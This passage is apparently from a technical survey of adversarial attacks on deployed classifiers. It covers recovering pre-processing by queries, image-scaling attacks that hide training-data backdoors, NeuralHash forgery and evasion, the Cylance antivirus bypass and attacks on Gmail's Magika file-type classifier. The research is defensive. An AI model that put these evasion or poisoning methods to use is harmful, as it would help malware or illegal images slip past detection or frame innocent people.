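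Croft and colleagues also varied the resizing method and found that it made little difference. This seems to contradict the experiments on ResNet-18, but the attackers in the two studies knew different things. Sitawarin and colleagues' unaware attacker ignored resizing. In the face study, the attacker prepared for resizing, but with a different method from the system's. Knowing that a step exists may help an attacker more than knowing exactly how the system carries it out.

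### Smaller losses for surrogates

In a transfer attack, an attacker alters pictures to fool a surrogate model and then uses them against the target. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, noticed that earlier studies of these attacks often fed the altered pictures directly into the target model or merely resized them. They built a test that applies each target's normal pre-processing instead. For a ResNet-50 target, the test resizes the altered picture to 256 pixels a side and then crops it to 224.

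The researchers prepared a simple gradient attack on a surrogate and tried it against a range of popular image classifiers, using pictures that all the targets normally classified correctly. The targets misclassified 13.84% of the altered pictures without pre-processing and 12.21% with it, so pre-processing stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

That loss is small compared with those in the face study. The attack was already weak, and an alteration that fools several different models probably doesn't depend on the exact value of each pixel. An attack fitted closely to an exact copy of one model can be much more fragile. But the two studies involve different tasks and different limits on the alteration, so the comparison is only suggestive.

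### Working out how a system prepares its inputs

An attacker can often look up the pre-processing. Developers who publish a model usually publish its recommended input size and resizing method too, and many users don't change them. If this information isn't available, the attacker may be able to recover it by querying the system.

Sitawarin and colleagues did this by guessing a method and checking the guess. They first searched for two pictures that the system answered differently, even though they differed in only one pixel, by the smallest step an image file can record. The two pictures lie just on either side of a decision boundary, so nearly any disturbance will change the answer for at least one of them. Finding such a pair takes about 40 queries.

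The attacker then guesses, for example, that the system cuts 16 pixels from each edge. If the guess is right, changing only those pixels can't affect the answers. If it is wrong and some of those pixels reach the model, the changes will probably push one of the pictures across the boundary. When both answers stay the same through several trials, the attacker accepts the guess. The method also works for resizing and compression, using changes that the guessed step would erase.

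The researchers tested this on classifiers that developers had published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They chose Hugging Face because they could check their results against the published settings.

| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| One of the common resizing methods | 48.7 |
| Any crop around the centre | 52.0 |
| Any JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70.0 |
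| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |

An attacker who assumes that the vendor followed common practice therefore needs fewer than a tenth of the queries for resizing. Even 632 queries is few compared with the 5,000 that the researchers allowed for attacking a single picture, and the attacker has to make them only once. Extracting a whole neural network usually takes far more queries.

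Each experiment covered only ten models, all of which sorted photographs into the same 1,000 categories. The method works only if the attacker's list of guesses includes the right answer. A vendor can make guessing much harder by using an unusual processing step, or one that depends on a secret key or secret positions in a file. The search also submits many nearly identical pictures, which is the pattern that Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed their detector to catch. But that detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison, so an attacker might identify a common resizing method before being detected, or lose only one account in the process.

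### Several steps in a row

Real systems usually combine several pre-processing steps. An attacker can recover them one at a time by treating the later steps as part of the model, but knowing them all doesn't completely restore the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three combinations using QEBA, this time requiring the attack to produce a particular wrong answer, which takes more distortion than producing any wrong answer. Without pre-processing, the attack needed a distortion of 19.1.

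| Steps | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Resize from 512 to 224, round to 64 levels | 89.8 | 49.0 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 256 levels | 122.4 | 97.9 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, compress with JPEG | 283.1 | 153.7 |

With the last combination, the aware attack still needed eight times as much distortion as an attack on the bare model. These ordinary steps therefore give a vendor some protection from query attacks, even if the attacker has identified all of them. But the attacker in this experiment saw only labels. Someone with the model's weights can use gradients, which work better against such combinations.

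### Preparing for many pipelines at once

Attackers who can't identify the pre-processing can instead look for an alteration that works with many versions of it. If A₁ to A_N are N possible ways of preparing the input, the attacker minimises the average loss,

L(x′) = (1/N) × [L₁(x′) + L₂(x′) + … + L_N(x′)],

where L₁ measures how badly the attack does if the system uses A₁, and so on. An alteration that works only with one crop scores poorly on the others, so the search favours alterations that survive them all.

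Croft and colleagues averaged over nine versions of the input processing at each step, five with different face detectors and four with different resizing. For attacks originally prepared with MTCNN, the biggest improvements were against the OpenCV system. LowKey's success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.90, and the other two attacks' rates rose from 0.69 to 0.89 and from 0.84 to 0.90. Croft and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27% in their abstract, although the largest gain in these success rates is 24 percentage points.

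The broader attack is weaker against any one system. When the system used MTCNN, the detector the original attack expected, the average similarity after LowKey was −0.58 with the original attack and −0.17 with the broader one. The broader attack still succeeded every time because −0.17 was well below the threshold for a match, but it could have failed more often than the original on a system with a smaller gap between the two. The test also somewhat favored the attacker, because the detectors used to prepare the attack came from the same software library as those in the target systems, and could include the target's own. The results may not carry over to a system with an unfamiliar detector.

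Making random changes while preparing an attack also helps it transfer. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of resizing, shifting, adding noise and dropping parts of the alteration. The best combination reduced the targets' accuracy to 42.42%, averaged over ten surrogates. These changes make an attack less dependent on both the surrogate and the pre-processing, so not all of the improvement comes from surviving pre-processing. More variety did not always help, as adding two further kinds of change to the best combination raised accuracy to 43.12% and 44.11%.

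### Pre-processing as a defence

Pre-processing often disrupts attacks by accident, so researchers have tried using it as a defence. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *FAdeML*, put smoothing filters in front of a traffic-sign classifier. These filters remove fine patterns by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. Attacks prepared at the model's own input, including one that made the classifier read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, no longer worked. The researchers then prepared an attack that accounted for the filter, and it fooled the classifier again.

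Beyond a certain strength, the filters also blurred features that the classifier needed, and its accuracy fell. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) found the same limit when they tested filters against four attacks.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they would withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven of the defences, including several based on pre-processing, worked mainly by making gradients useless. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

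Rounding colour values does this in the same way as quantising a model, by making the gradient zero almost everywhere. But a step meant to clean a picture has to leave it looking much the same, so t(x) is close to x. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real pre-processing to get the model's answer, then calculated the gradient as if the pre-processing weren't there:

∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = t(x).

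The result is slightly wrong at each step but points in a useful direction, and over many steps the attack succeeds. Other defences changed each picture at random, so that the attacker couldn't predict what would reach the model. Against these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random changes. They needed to know only the range of changes the system might make, not which one it would make next.

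| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, rounding, JPEG or rebuilding parts of the picture | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding, a way of rewriting colour values as steps | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces a picture with a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

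The developers of the random resizing defence thought it computationally impossible to attack so many variations at once. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the system in all ten tries.

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a better choice of levels could make rounding an effective defence. Rounding works for simple pictures of handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white. If the system rounds each value to 0 or 1, an attacker who can change values by 0.3 can't move a pixel from 0.1 past the boundary at 0.5. Photographs have values all along the scale, and a tiny change can move a pixel at 0.49 past that boundary. Using more levels keeps more of the photograph's detail but puts more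 boundaries within the attacker's reach. The researchers chose levels to suit each collection of pictures, but this gave little protection except on the simplest collections.

A badly designed cleaning step can even help the attacker. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied neural networks that try to remove adversarial alterations before a picture reaches the classifier. They put these networks in front of classifiers that adversarial training had already made somewhat resistant to attack. Against attackers who knew about the cleaning network, the combined system could be less resistant than the classifier alone. In one test, the attack caused the cleaning network to increase the average difference between the altered pictures and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68. Training the cleaning network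 on attacks against the whole system reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

In all these failures, the attacker knows the pre-processing as well as the model. The same defences may well stop an attacker who has an exact copy of the model but knows nothing about the pre-processing. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the defence that rebuilds pictures from patches might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact process. That protection would depend on the vendor keeping the process secret. Standard steps that an attacker can identify with 50 queries offer little protection of this kind.

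Some defences that fail against white-box attacks can still hinder query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which adding a little random noise to each input interfered with all the label-only attacks of the time. The noise hides the small differences between answers that such attacks depend on. An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't have to rely on those answers, so the noise offers much less protection once the weights have leaked.

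### When resizing is the weak point

An attacker can also make use of the pixels that resizing ignores. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a large picture that looks like one thing to a person but shrinks to a picture of something else. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels per side to 224, the attacker needs to replace only the 4.8% of pixels that the system copies. Most of the large picture stays as it was, but the model receives only the replacements.

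Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe the general method as an optimisation problem. If a is the picture that people should see and b is the small picture that the model should receive, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that makes

‖δ‖² as small as possible, while scale(a + δ) ≈ b.

The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the model's input size, not the weights, because the model correctly classifies the picture it receives. A better model would give the attacker the same result. An exact copy of the model usually reveals the input size but not the scaling method, while the guess-and-check queries can reveal both.

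Quiring and Rieck used the attack to hide tampering with training data. They added a small black square to some training pictures and gave them all the same label, so that the model learned to associate the square with that label. Anyone could then make the model report that label by adding the square to another picture. Changing 5% of the training data made this work almost every time. Anyone checking the training pictures would normally see the square, but the researchers hid it so that it appeared clearly only after resizing. Hiding the square didn't reduce the success rate.

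A vendor can look for such pictures by shrinking each one, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. If shrinking changed the content, the two should look different. Quiring and Rieck tested two automatic versions of this check, one that compares the number of pixels at each brightness and one that also considers their positions. Neither reliably detected the hidden square, which was too small to affect the totals much. Both could detect changes to a whole picture, but much less reliably when the attacker matched the hidden picture's brightness to that of the visible one.

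Preventing these attacks is more promising than detecting them. If the scaling method averages every pixel in the large picture, the attacker can't rely on ignored pixels to keep the picture looking like the original, and has to change much more of what people see. Averaging doesn't stop ordinary adversarial examples. The face-recognition systems in Croft and colleagues' detector experiment used this kind of averaging, and attacks prepared with the right detector still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

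## What happens after the model: thresholds, rules and second checks

An altered input that still works after pre-processing and fools the model must also get past the post-processing. Post-processing makes the attack harder for someone who has only the model, because it hides information and adds conditions that the attack must meet.

### Answers that reveal less

The content filter calculates a violence score, but the person who uploads a photograph learns only whether it appears on the site. Most systems similarly give out a label and hide the score. A vendor can also round the scores or add random noise to them, which slows model extraction too.

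Rounding removes the small differences that many query attacks depend on. In the linear model described earlier, changing one colour value moved the score by about 0.00001. If the site published scores to two decimal places, most tests of a single value would show no change. The attacker would have to change about a thousand values at once, all in the right direction, to move the score by 0.01.

An attacker can average noise away, at a price. Suppose two versions of a picture differ by 0.001 in score, and the site adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every answer. If the attacker submits each version n times and compares the averages, the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of

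0.01 × √(2/n).

Reducing this to 0.0005, half the difference the attacker is looking for, takes n = 800, or 1,600 queries for one comparison. If the system always adds the same noise to the same picture, repeating a query does not help.

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of noise on perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits calculated from a picture. Resized or recompressed copies get nearly the same bits, and other pictures get different ones, so a website can use these hashes to recognise known illegal images. The researchers tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, using attacks in which the attacker could see the hashes but not how the programs worked. They allowed up to 5,000 queries for each of 100 photographs. An attack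 succeeded if it changed at least 30% of the bits while keeping the distortion below a set limit. They then repeated the strongest attacks with a defence that flips 10% of the bits at random.

| Program | Length of hash | Best attack, no noise | Same attack, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 92% | 27% |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 28% | 2% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 1% | 0% |

The noise also makes it harder for the system to recognise illegal images. Flipping 10% of a 96-bit hash changes nine or ten bits, so a system that looked for exact matches would no longer recognise the images. The defence suits only systems that accept near matches, and they would have to accept looser matches than before.

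None of this hinders the offline work of an attacker who has white-box access to an exact copy of the model, because the attacker can compute every score in full and without noise.

### Conditions the attack must also meet

A wrong score leads to a wrong decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Liang and colleagues got a page past Chrome's phishing filter with a score of 0.4591, but the filter would have caught it at the threshold of 0.2 that Google later used for a time. To evade that threshold, the attacker would have had to push the total L down to ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, instead of stopping just below zero. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can leave a wide margin, but this usually means altering the input more.

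The effect of a second model or a rule depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose a malware scanner has two detectors, and an altered file fools one with probability 0.3 and the other, independently, with probability 0.2. If either detector can block the file alone, the attacker has to fool both:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

If the scanner blocks a file only when both detectors object, the attacker has to fool just one:

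1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

The attacker has a 30% chance of evading the first detector alone. Adding the second cuts that chance to 6% if an alarm from either detector is enough, but raises it to 44% if both must agree. Vendors still have a good reason to require agreement, as Google did for Chrome's filter in 2016, because it reduces false alarms.

Independence matters as much as the arrangement. For an attacker who has to fool both stages, the general formula is

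P(fool both) = P(fool the model) × P(fool the second stage, given that the model is fooled).

The last term could be far above 0.2 if, for example, the vendor trained both detectors on the same data, since attacks often transfer between such models. An added stage therefore helps when the attacker must pass it to get the result they want and inputs that fool the model seldom fool the added stage too.

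### Thirty events before the system acts

Some systems act only after several suspicious events. Suppose an attacker tries to get an innocent person's account reported by sending them harmless pictures altered to match a list of banned ones. Every picture fools the copied model. A second check, which the attacker can't examine or practise on, wrongly confirms each picture with probability 0.2. The system reports an account after 30 confirmed pictures.

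If the second check's mistakes on different pictures are independent, the chance that 30 pictures are enough is 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. But the attacker may be able to send more than 30. The mistakes may also be correlated, for example because the attacker made all the pictures by one method, which the check either catches or doesn't. In that case, the whole batch passes with probability 0.2, whatever its size. The worst case for the vendor is a second check with the same weaknesses as the model, because then every picture passes.

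| Pictures sent | Mistakes independent | All pass or all fail | Second check shares the model's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10⁻²¹ | 20% | 100% |
| 150 | 53% | 20% | 100% |
| 200 | 97% | 20% | 100% |

If the mistakes are independent, counting events protects very well against an attacker who can send only 30 pictures but hardly at all against one who can send 200. So the vendor also has to limit the number of attempts.

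Requiring several matches before the system acts helps an attacker who wants it *not* to act. Suppose someone has 200 banned pictures and alters each so that it escapes detection with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. A system that acted on the first match would miss this person with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. On average 20 of the pictures would match, so a system that waited for 30 matches would miss the person about 98% of the time.

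### Apple's design for NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photographs people upload to iCloud. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the design. The phone would calculate each photograph's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted database of hashes of known illegal images. Each hash in the database had to come from child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions.

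The encryption hid the result of the comparison from the phone, which attached it in unreadable form to the upload. Apple's servers could read an account's matches only once their number passed a threshold, initially 30. The servers would then apply a second perceptual hash, unrelated to NeuralHash, to low-resolution versions of the matching photographs. If it confirmed the finding, Apple's staff would look at the pictures before closing the account and reporting its owner. A phone's owner would therefore have the model but would not get even a label from the system.

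Apple compared 100 million innocent photographs with the database and found three false matches. For safety, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it measured, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of five million photographs would contain five false matches on average. If false matches occurred independently, the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

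It is fair to assume that most accidental false matches are independent, though less so in a library with hundreds of shots of the same scene. The assumption fails completely when someone produces false matches on purpose, which is why Apple included the second hash.

### Forging a match and avoiding one

The model became public within weeks of the announcement. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, a post of 18 August 2021, noted that the algorithm was already in the iPhone's iOS 14.3 software. According to Vice's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published the details, and hours later someone else claimed to have found a collision, two clearly different pictures with the same hash.

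Apple told Vice that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, and that the algorithm was never supposed to be secret. If so, the researchers had an exact copy of the generic model but only a surrogate, probably a very close one, for the model Apple meant to use. Apple also pointed to the second hash on its servers. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a false alert would require access to the hash database, more than 30 colliding images, and a way to get them all onto the victim's phone.

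Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes two attacks the extracted model might help with. In forgery, the attacker tries to frame someone by making a harmless picture that matches the database. In evasion, the attacker alters an illegal picture so that it no longer matches.

A forger had to know a hash in the secret database, fool the second hash and get past a human reviewer. The database was the weakest of these obstacles, since anyone who had one of the listed images could calculate its hash with the extracted model. An evader faced none of them, because a picture that didn't match on the phone never reached the second hash or the reviewers. The copied model was therefore nearly as good as a copy of the whole system for evasion, but far worse for forgery. Evaders could more simply turn off uploads to iCloud.

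Educated Guesswork also asks how independent the second hash was, and shows that two hashes can look different without being independent. If the second hash were made by putting the first through SHA-1, a standard function that scrambles its input, a picture's two hashes would look unrelated. But any two pictures that shared the first hash would also share the second, so the extra check would stop no forgeries. Apple couldn't publish the second hash without weakening it, but it could have published statistics on how often the two hashes made the same mistakes. The human reviewers would still have caught most forgeries, unless an attacker sent so many that they couldn't keep up.

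Chance collisions were rare. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) compared 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a public collection, and found two pairs of unrelated pictures with identical hashes, including a nail and a ski. The post gives the rate as two in 2 trillion pairs, but it counts each pair twice, so the correct rate is about two in 1 trillion. This is roughly consistent with Apple's figure, depending on the undisclosed size of the database. Roboflow said it was unclear how hard it would be to make one picture that fooled both hashes.

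### Later tests of the extracted model

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, took NeuralHash from a Mac and rebuilt it so they could compute gradients. NeuralHash shrinks a picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network with 1.8 million weights turns this into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point. Ninety-six fixed planes divide the space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on. Across 100,000 pictures, the rebuilt model and another extracted copy disagreed on a single bit.

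To test forgery, the researchers used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for Apple's secret database. They altered each of 10,000 other pictures to try to make its hash match the closest dog hash, and produced an exact match for 90.81%. Most of the altered pictures had hardly noticeable patches of colour, though some were conspicuous.

Evasion was even easier. The researchers changed at least one bit for every picture, in about five steps on average, which is enough to defeat a system that requires an exact match. They could also flip more than half the bits for every picture without much visible damage. When they altered as few pixels as possible, they succeeded for 98.21% of the pictures, changing 21.5 pixels on average.

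Someone trying to evade detection may not need the model. Mirroring a picture changed 29% of the bits in its hash on average, and rotating it by one degree changed more than 5%. Struppek and colleagues conclude that a second hash on the server could reduce the risk of forged matches, and that blocking access to gradients would hinder the optimised attacks. But they conclude that neither measure would stop people from evading detection with ordinary image editing.

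*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) describes white-box attacks as fairly well developed and black-box attacks, made without the weights, as underexplored. When Madden and colleagues later tried to forge matches through queries alone, they never got a picture's hash to within 10% of the target's bits for any of the three programs. Struppek and colleagues, who had the weights, got exact matches 90.81% of the time. This suggests that the weights are very valuable to a forger, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Madden and colleagues strictly limited distortion and allowed only 5,000 queries, while Struppek and colleagues set no fixed limit on distortion and could aim for the nearest of more than 20,000 hashes.

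Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Outsiders could never test the second hash or the reviewers, so the research shows how weak the first stage was but not how well the later stages would have stopped forgeries.

### Cylance's override

Apple's later stages could only clear accounts that the model had wrongly flagged, which does not help a forger. The antivirus product CylancePROTECT also had a later stage that could clear files, which is what the author of a malicious file wants.

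Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the company's researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product. Cylance had obfuscated the code and encrypted the model, but the product contained the key. The model was a neural network that judged each file by 7,000 features and scored it from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Another mechanism then compared the file with a few dozen stored profiles. If the file was similar enough to one of them, the product treated it as harmless or malicious regardless of the score. The researchers suspected that the developers had added this override to correct the network's mistakes quickly.

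Someone with a copy of the network alone wouldn't have known about the override. The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the favoured programs, but judged that this had little chance of working, because the comparison used thousands of features and some were very hard to change. However, the list of profiles also showed which harmless programs had caused the vendor problems, and the researchers guessed that the vendor had since retrained the network to favour similar programs. The guess was right, or at least it led them to a strong bias in the network that an attacker could exploit with little effort. Searching the network's thousands of features without this hint had seemed overwhelmingly difficult.

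The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to +999. The same approach worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and, in its strongest version, on 88.54% of a set of 384 malicious files. The researchers also ran some of the altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance and found that no other part of the product stopped them, which they couldn't have learned from a copy of the network.

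The vendor disputed the claim of a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed to other protections such as memory defence and script control. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the technique succeeded 50% of the time in the vendor's internal tests, compared with the roughly 85% reported by the researchers. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with several malicious files to choose from would soon find one that worked.

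BlackBerry Cylance responded by adding checks for tampered features, changing the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. Connected customers began receiving the fix automatically on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight's report. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but that Skylight couldn't check the business edition. That month, BlackBerry Cylance's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reported that the latest CylancePROTECT detected every altered file when the testing company SE Labs tried the original technique and others. BlackBerry Cylance had commissioned the test, and the announcement doesn't give the number of files.

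The CERT Coordination Center expected the correction to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar ones. It advised customers to add another layer of detection, for example on the mail server, and advised developers to keep using traditional methods alongside machine learning. Skylight Cyber recommended much the same. Such layers help because each can block a file on its own, so an attacker has to fool them all.

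Antivirus vendors can hardly avoid making exceptions, because customers won't tolerate a product that keeps blocking a popular program. An exception for one exact file is of little use to an attacker, since malware is never that file, but the vendor has to add a new entry whenever the program changes. Cylance's profiles saved that work by accepting any file that was similar enough. This gave attackers something to imitate, although Skylight found the imitation too hard. The profiles also carried labels, including the name of the program that led the researchers to the bias. Cylance could have left those names out of the copy it shipped.

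## Gmail's file-type classifier: the value of a copy measured

Skylight's researchers had to get past Cylance's encryption to reach its model, but Google had published one of the models in Gmail's malware defences. That model, Magika, identifies an attachment's file type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind compared attacks prepared on the exact model with attacks prepared on various imitations. Their results show how much each kind of copy helped an attacker against a single product.

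### How Gmail checks an attachment

Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on all of them. A fast check first compares each file with signatures, which are features of known malware. If it finds nothing, one or more classifiers identify the file's type, such as PDF or Windows program, and send the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. That scanner looks for less obvious signs of malware.

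Magika is one of the classifiers in the middle. It takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and passes these 1,536 bytes to a neural network. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe the first version in *Magika*. It recognised 113 types of file and had only a megabyte of weights. Each type has its own confidence threshold, and if none is reached, Magika reports only generic text or unknown data.

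In the formula S(x) = g(f(t(x))), t selects the bytes, f is the network, and g includes the thresholds and the specialised scanner. An attacker who fools Magika gets a malicious PDF sent to the wrong scanner, such as the one for Windows programs, which checks for other things. This does not by itself make Gmail classify the file as harmless.

Google had good reason to use Magika anyway. In a test on 1.2 million files, its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 99%. The best older tool scored 88%, even counting only the types it supported. Older tools are also easy to confuse. In an example from Fratantonio and colleagues, the standard Unix tool *file* identified a line of JavaScript as plain text until someone removed the spaces around an equals sign. According to Google, Magika's accuracy allowed specialised document scanners to examine 11% more files. Magika's developers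 never claimed it could resist deliberate attacks, and they invited others to look for adversarial examples.

### What each kind of copy was worth

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the published weights, and confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and watching how it treated them. Anyone who had downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to an exact copy of the model. They also had the code that selects the bytes, which someone who copies a model often has to work out separately. They did not have the signatures, the other classifiers or the specialised scanners.

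The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. In the simpler test, an altered file did not have to keep working. In a stricter test on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, the file had to remain valid and still do what it did before. To see what an attacker would lose without the exact weights, the researchers also trained their own versions of Magika on files from similar sources, and changed the target in ways that Google could keep secret.

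| Attack prepared on | Target | Files | Bytes changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact model | Published Magika | Seven formats, must stay valid | 13 | 90% |
| The exact model | Published Magika | All 113 types, may break | 10 | 90% |
| One retrained model | Magika with different random choices in training | All 113 types, may break | 10 | 35% |
| Many retrained models | The same | All 113 types, may break | Varied | Close to that of the exact model |
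| Up to 4,096 models with varied byte offsets | Magika with hidden byte offsets | All 113 types | Not stated | Over 90% |
| 512 models with different keys | Magika with keyed pre-processing | All 113 types | 50 | 20% |

Thirteen bytes are 0.8% of what Magika reads, though they are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes. Requiring files to stay valid made the attack only slightly harder. Office documents needed the most changes, but the attack succeeded for all seven formats when the number of changes was unlimited.

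The drop from 90% to 35% is what an attacker loses by having one close imitation instead of the real weights. This may underestimate the loss, because elsewhere in the paper five changed bytes were enough to reach 90% with the exact model. Attackers can make up the loss by training more imitations and looking for an alteration that fools all of them. Even a second imitation helped considerably.

Hiding the byte offsets meant that this took more work. The target still read 1,536 bytes, but from slices that could begin up to a few hundred bytes away from the published positions. An attack prepared for one selection of bytes often failed on another, as happens with cropped photographs. The researchers got around this by using very large groups of surrogates, each trained on a different guess at the offsets. They could use fewer surrogates by sending test files to the target and using its answers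 to narrow down the offsets.

Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in 6 days and 21 hours on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 4,096 surrogates would take about 77 years on one card, or about nine months on a hundred. But the original training made 30 passes through the data, and accuracy was very high after the first few. With three passes per surrogate, a hundred cards could finish in about a month. That would deter someone sending ordinary spam, but a well-funded criminal group or a government could afford it.

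### Other attempts to separate the two models

Nasr and colleagues tried three more ways to make the private model differ from the public one. Changing the architecture made attacks prepared on a single surrogate less successful, but attackers did better when they trained surrogates with various architectures.

Another method, similarity unpairing, is to train the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's, which misleads an attacker who relies on the published weights. This barely affected the public model's accuracy. It worked against an attacker who used only that model, but much less well once the attacker used the same training method to produce more surrogates.

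Adversarial training made the private model more resistant to small changes, but attacks still succeeded almost every time when they changed more bytes than the training had covered. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Magika processes hundreds of billions of files a week, according to Google's web page for the project. If the two-point loss held for real traffic, the classifier would make two billion more mistakes for every hundred billion files.

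### Getting a whole file through Gmail

The 90% success rate is for fooling Magika, and the researchers did not measure a success rate for Gmail as a whole. With Gmail's permission, they tested the complete system by sending a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

The file had to get past other checks besides Magika. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it, and altered it to deceive traditional file-type tools as well. They gave the file no extension because Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in .exe, and appears to send any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika reports.

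Without an extension, the recipient's computer may not open the file in the right program. The researchers' PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, an attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension, and some people would be suspicious of such a file. The researchers checked that the malware still worked for the files in this demonstration, but they did not check every format in the larger tests.

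An exact copy of the model therefore helped the attacker greatly with one stage but did not directly help with the others. The attacker learned about the extension rules by trying to send attachments, as any Gmail user could.

### A secret key in the pre-processing

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the selected bytes before the network receives them. It uses part of AES, the cipher that phone developers use to encrypt model files. AES divides data into blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's input makes 96 blocks. It then puts each block through repeated rounds of substitution, rearrangement and mixing, controlled by a secret key. Google's version uses a single round. If K is the key, the classifier calculates

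f_K(t_K(x)),

where t_K selects and scrambles the bytes and f_K is a network trained on bytes scrambled with that key. The network can still learn to recognise file types, because the same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block. An attacker without the key does not know which numbers reach the network, and the gradients of the public model apply to different numbers.

Using a single round of AES is a compromise between security and accuracy. Changing one byte of a block changes four bytes after one standard round and all 16 after two. More rounds would hide more from an attacker, but they would also make the network's inputs for similar files less alike. When the researchers added rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell significantly. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

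To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for alterations that fooled them all. Even with 50 changed bytes, these alterations fooled the target only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have had little to do with the surrogates, because the researchers found that enough random changes also fool the classifier. In a standard round, 50 changed bytes can alter up to 200 of the 1,536 bytes that reach the network. The researchers conclude that access to the public model no longer helps an attacker fool a private model protected this way.

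That claim covers only transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with white-box access to the full system, including the key, or by making many queries to the real classifier. They expect attacks made directly on the target to work better than those transferred from surrogates.

They also warn against judging an attack by the number of bytes it changes. A person might notice too many altered pixels in a photograph, but malware with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to a criminal as malware with 13, provided it still runs. The fall in the success rate therefore matters more than the rise from 13 bytes to 50. At a 20% success rate, an attacker with independently prepared files would fool the classifier once in five attempts on average, compared with nine times in ten before, but each failure sends the malware to the scanner most likely to recognise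 it.

It is also unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it suits Magika because file types have such different patterns that a network can still recognise them after some scrambling. The method might work less well on a harder task.

### What makes a secret worth keeping

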